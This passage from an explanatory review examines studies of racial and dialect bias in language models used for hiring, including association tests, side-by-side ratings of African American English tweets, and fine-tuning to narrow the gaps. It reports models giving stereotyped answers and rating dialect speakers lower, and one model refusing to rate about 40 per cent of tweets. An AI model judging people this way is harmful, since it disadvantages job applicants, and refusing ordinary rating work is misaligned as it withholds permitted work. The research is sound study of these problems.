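The fine-tuning may have taught the model to bring up discrimination as well as awareness, since one of the sample answers says that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of biased enforcement. The inserted activity is a cleaner test, and it had a smaller effect. The researchers set out to explain a model that is openly fair but has a hidden bias, yet the 8B model still gave stereotyped answers to 61.1 per cent of the direct questions before the repair.

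The larger difficulty is that Sun and colleagues count a match as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. This rule is defensible for a chatbot's answers, but a hiring prompt usually makes clear whether "Black" means race or colour. So although the experiment is good evidence that post-training can worsen an indirect measure of bias, it only weakly supports the conclusion that post-training makes a hiring tool more biased.

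### Do associations predict decisions?

Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's word associations, such as pairing "black" with unpleasant words, predict discriminatory decisions. They had the model do an association task and then make a decision. In one decision task, the model invented a Black candidate and a White one, along with an executive job and a secretarial job, and more often recommended that the White candidate apply for the executive job. Across all the decision tasks, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score.

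This support is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so its first answer could have influenced its second. The decisions also forced GPT-4 to choose between two people, and its answers were less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists still dispute how well association tests predict what people do. They don't want every model to score zero, because a model with no such associations might fail to recognise a stereotype. The scores may also depend on how an employer runs the model. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with models that reason before answering and found that this reduced the bias in some cases.

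The hiring tests described earlier are a better guide to hiring than association scores. In most of the recent tests, candidates with Black names did as well as those with White names or slightly better. An association score is a reason to run a paired test, but it can't replace one.

The evidence on dialect is less open to this objection, because the models matched people to jobs or judged whether they were hireable, although only from tweets and brief introductions. Most people write their CVs in something close to standard English, so dialect probably matters more when a model assesses interview transcripts or answers someone asking for career advice in everyday language. None of these studies tested either case.

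### Training against dialect bias

If labels have missed dialect, developers could extend them to cover it. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues tried a version of this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (May 2026). They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, and had three models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

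When the models rated tweets one at a time, they generally rated standard English slightly to moderately better. The differences usually grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 50% larger. In one side-by-side comparison, a model gave both versions 3 for intelligence, but rated the standard version 2 for incoherence and the other 5. The standard version also corrected spelling and punctuation, including "nite nite", so the versions differed in more than dialect.

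The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the same ratings it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits, including laziness and incoherence, and grew for others. When it compared them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and politeness. An employer who uses a model to rank candidates might therefore benefit little from training that improved how it scores them individually. Telling the model to ignore dialect sometimes worked better, but the effect was less consistent.

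Two problems make these results less certain. The paper's introduction lists intelligence, articulation and sophistication among the traits that improved in single ratings, but its results section lists all three among those that got worse. The two sets of ratings also cover different tweets, because the model refused to rate about 40 per cent of the tweets individually before the fine-tuning and only 3 to 5 per cent afterwards.

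Another part of the study counts against the simple hypothesis that models treat people fairly whenever the group signal is visible. If that were true, telling the models which dialect each tweet was in should have reduced the bias. It did reduce the gap in single ratings for two of the three models, but it widened the gap in side-by-side ratings for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Perhaps post-training covers prompts that name race explicitly but not prompts that name a dialect.

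### Moved, or never corrected?

The evidence on dialect mostly suggests bias that nobody corrected. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 found no significant change in dialect bias, and the 19-model study has no earlier figures for comparison. The increase in Llama 3 70B's stereotyped matches looks more like bias that moved, but Sun and colleagues compared the model before and after all of its post-training, so they can't tell whether labels against open racism or another part of the training caused the increase. The cause is similarly uncertain for the spillover between attributes, such as gender and physical appearance, described in the previous section.

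Developers need to know the cause because the remedies differ. If their labels never covered dialect, they can keep those labels and add pairs of answers to people who say the same thing in different dialects, including side-by-side comparisons. If the existing labels push bias towards dialect, new examples may only offset the damage those labels continue to do, so developers should change the labels too. Applicants lose out either way, and an audit that swaps only names would miss the dialect bias. As Törnberg points out, such an audit could even suggest that the model favours the people it marks down for their dialect.
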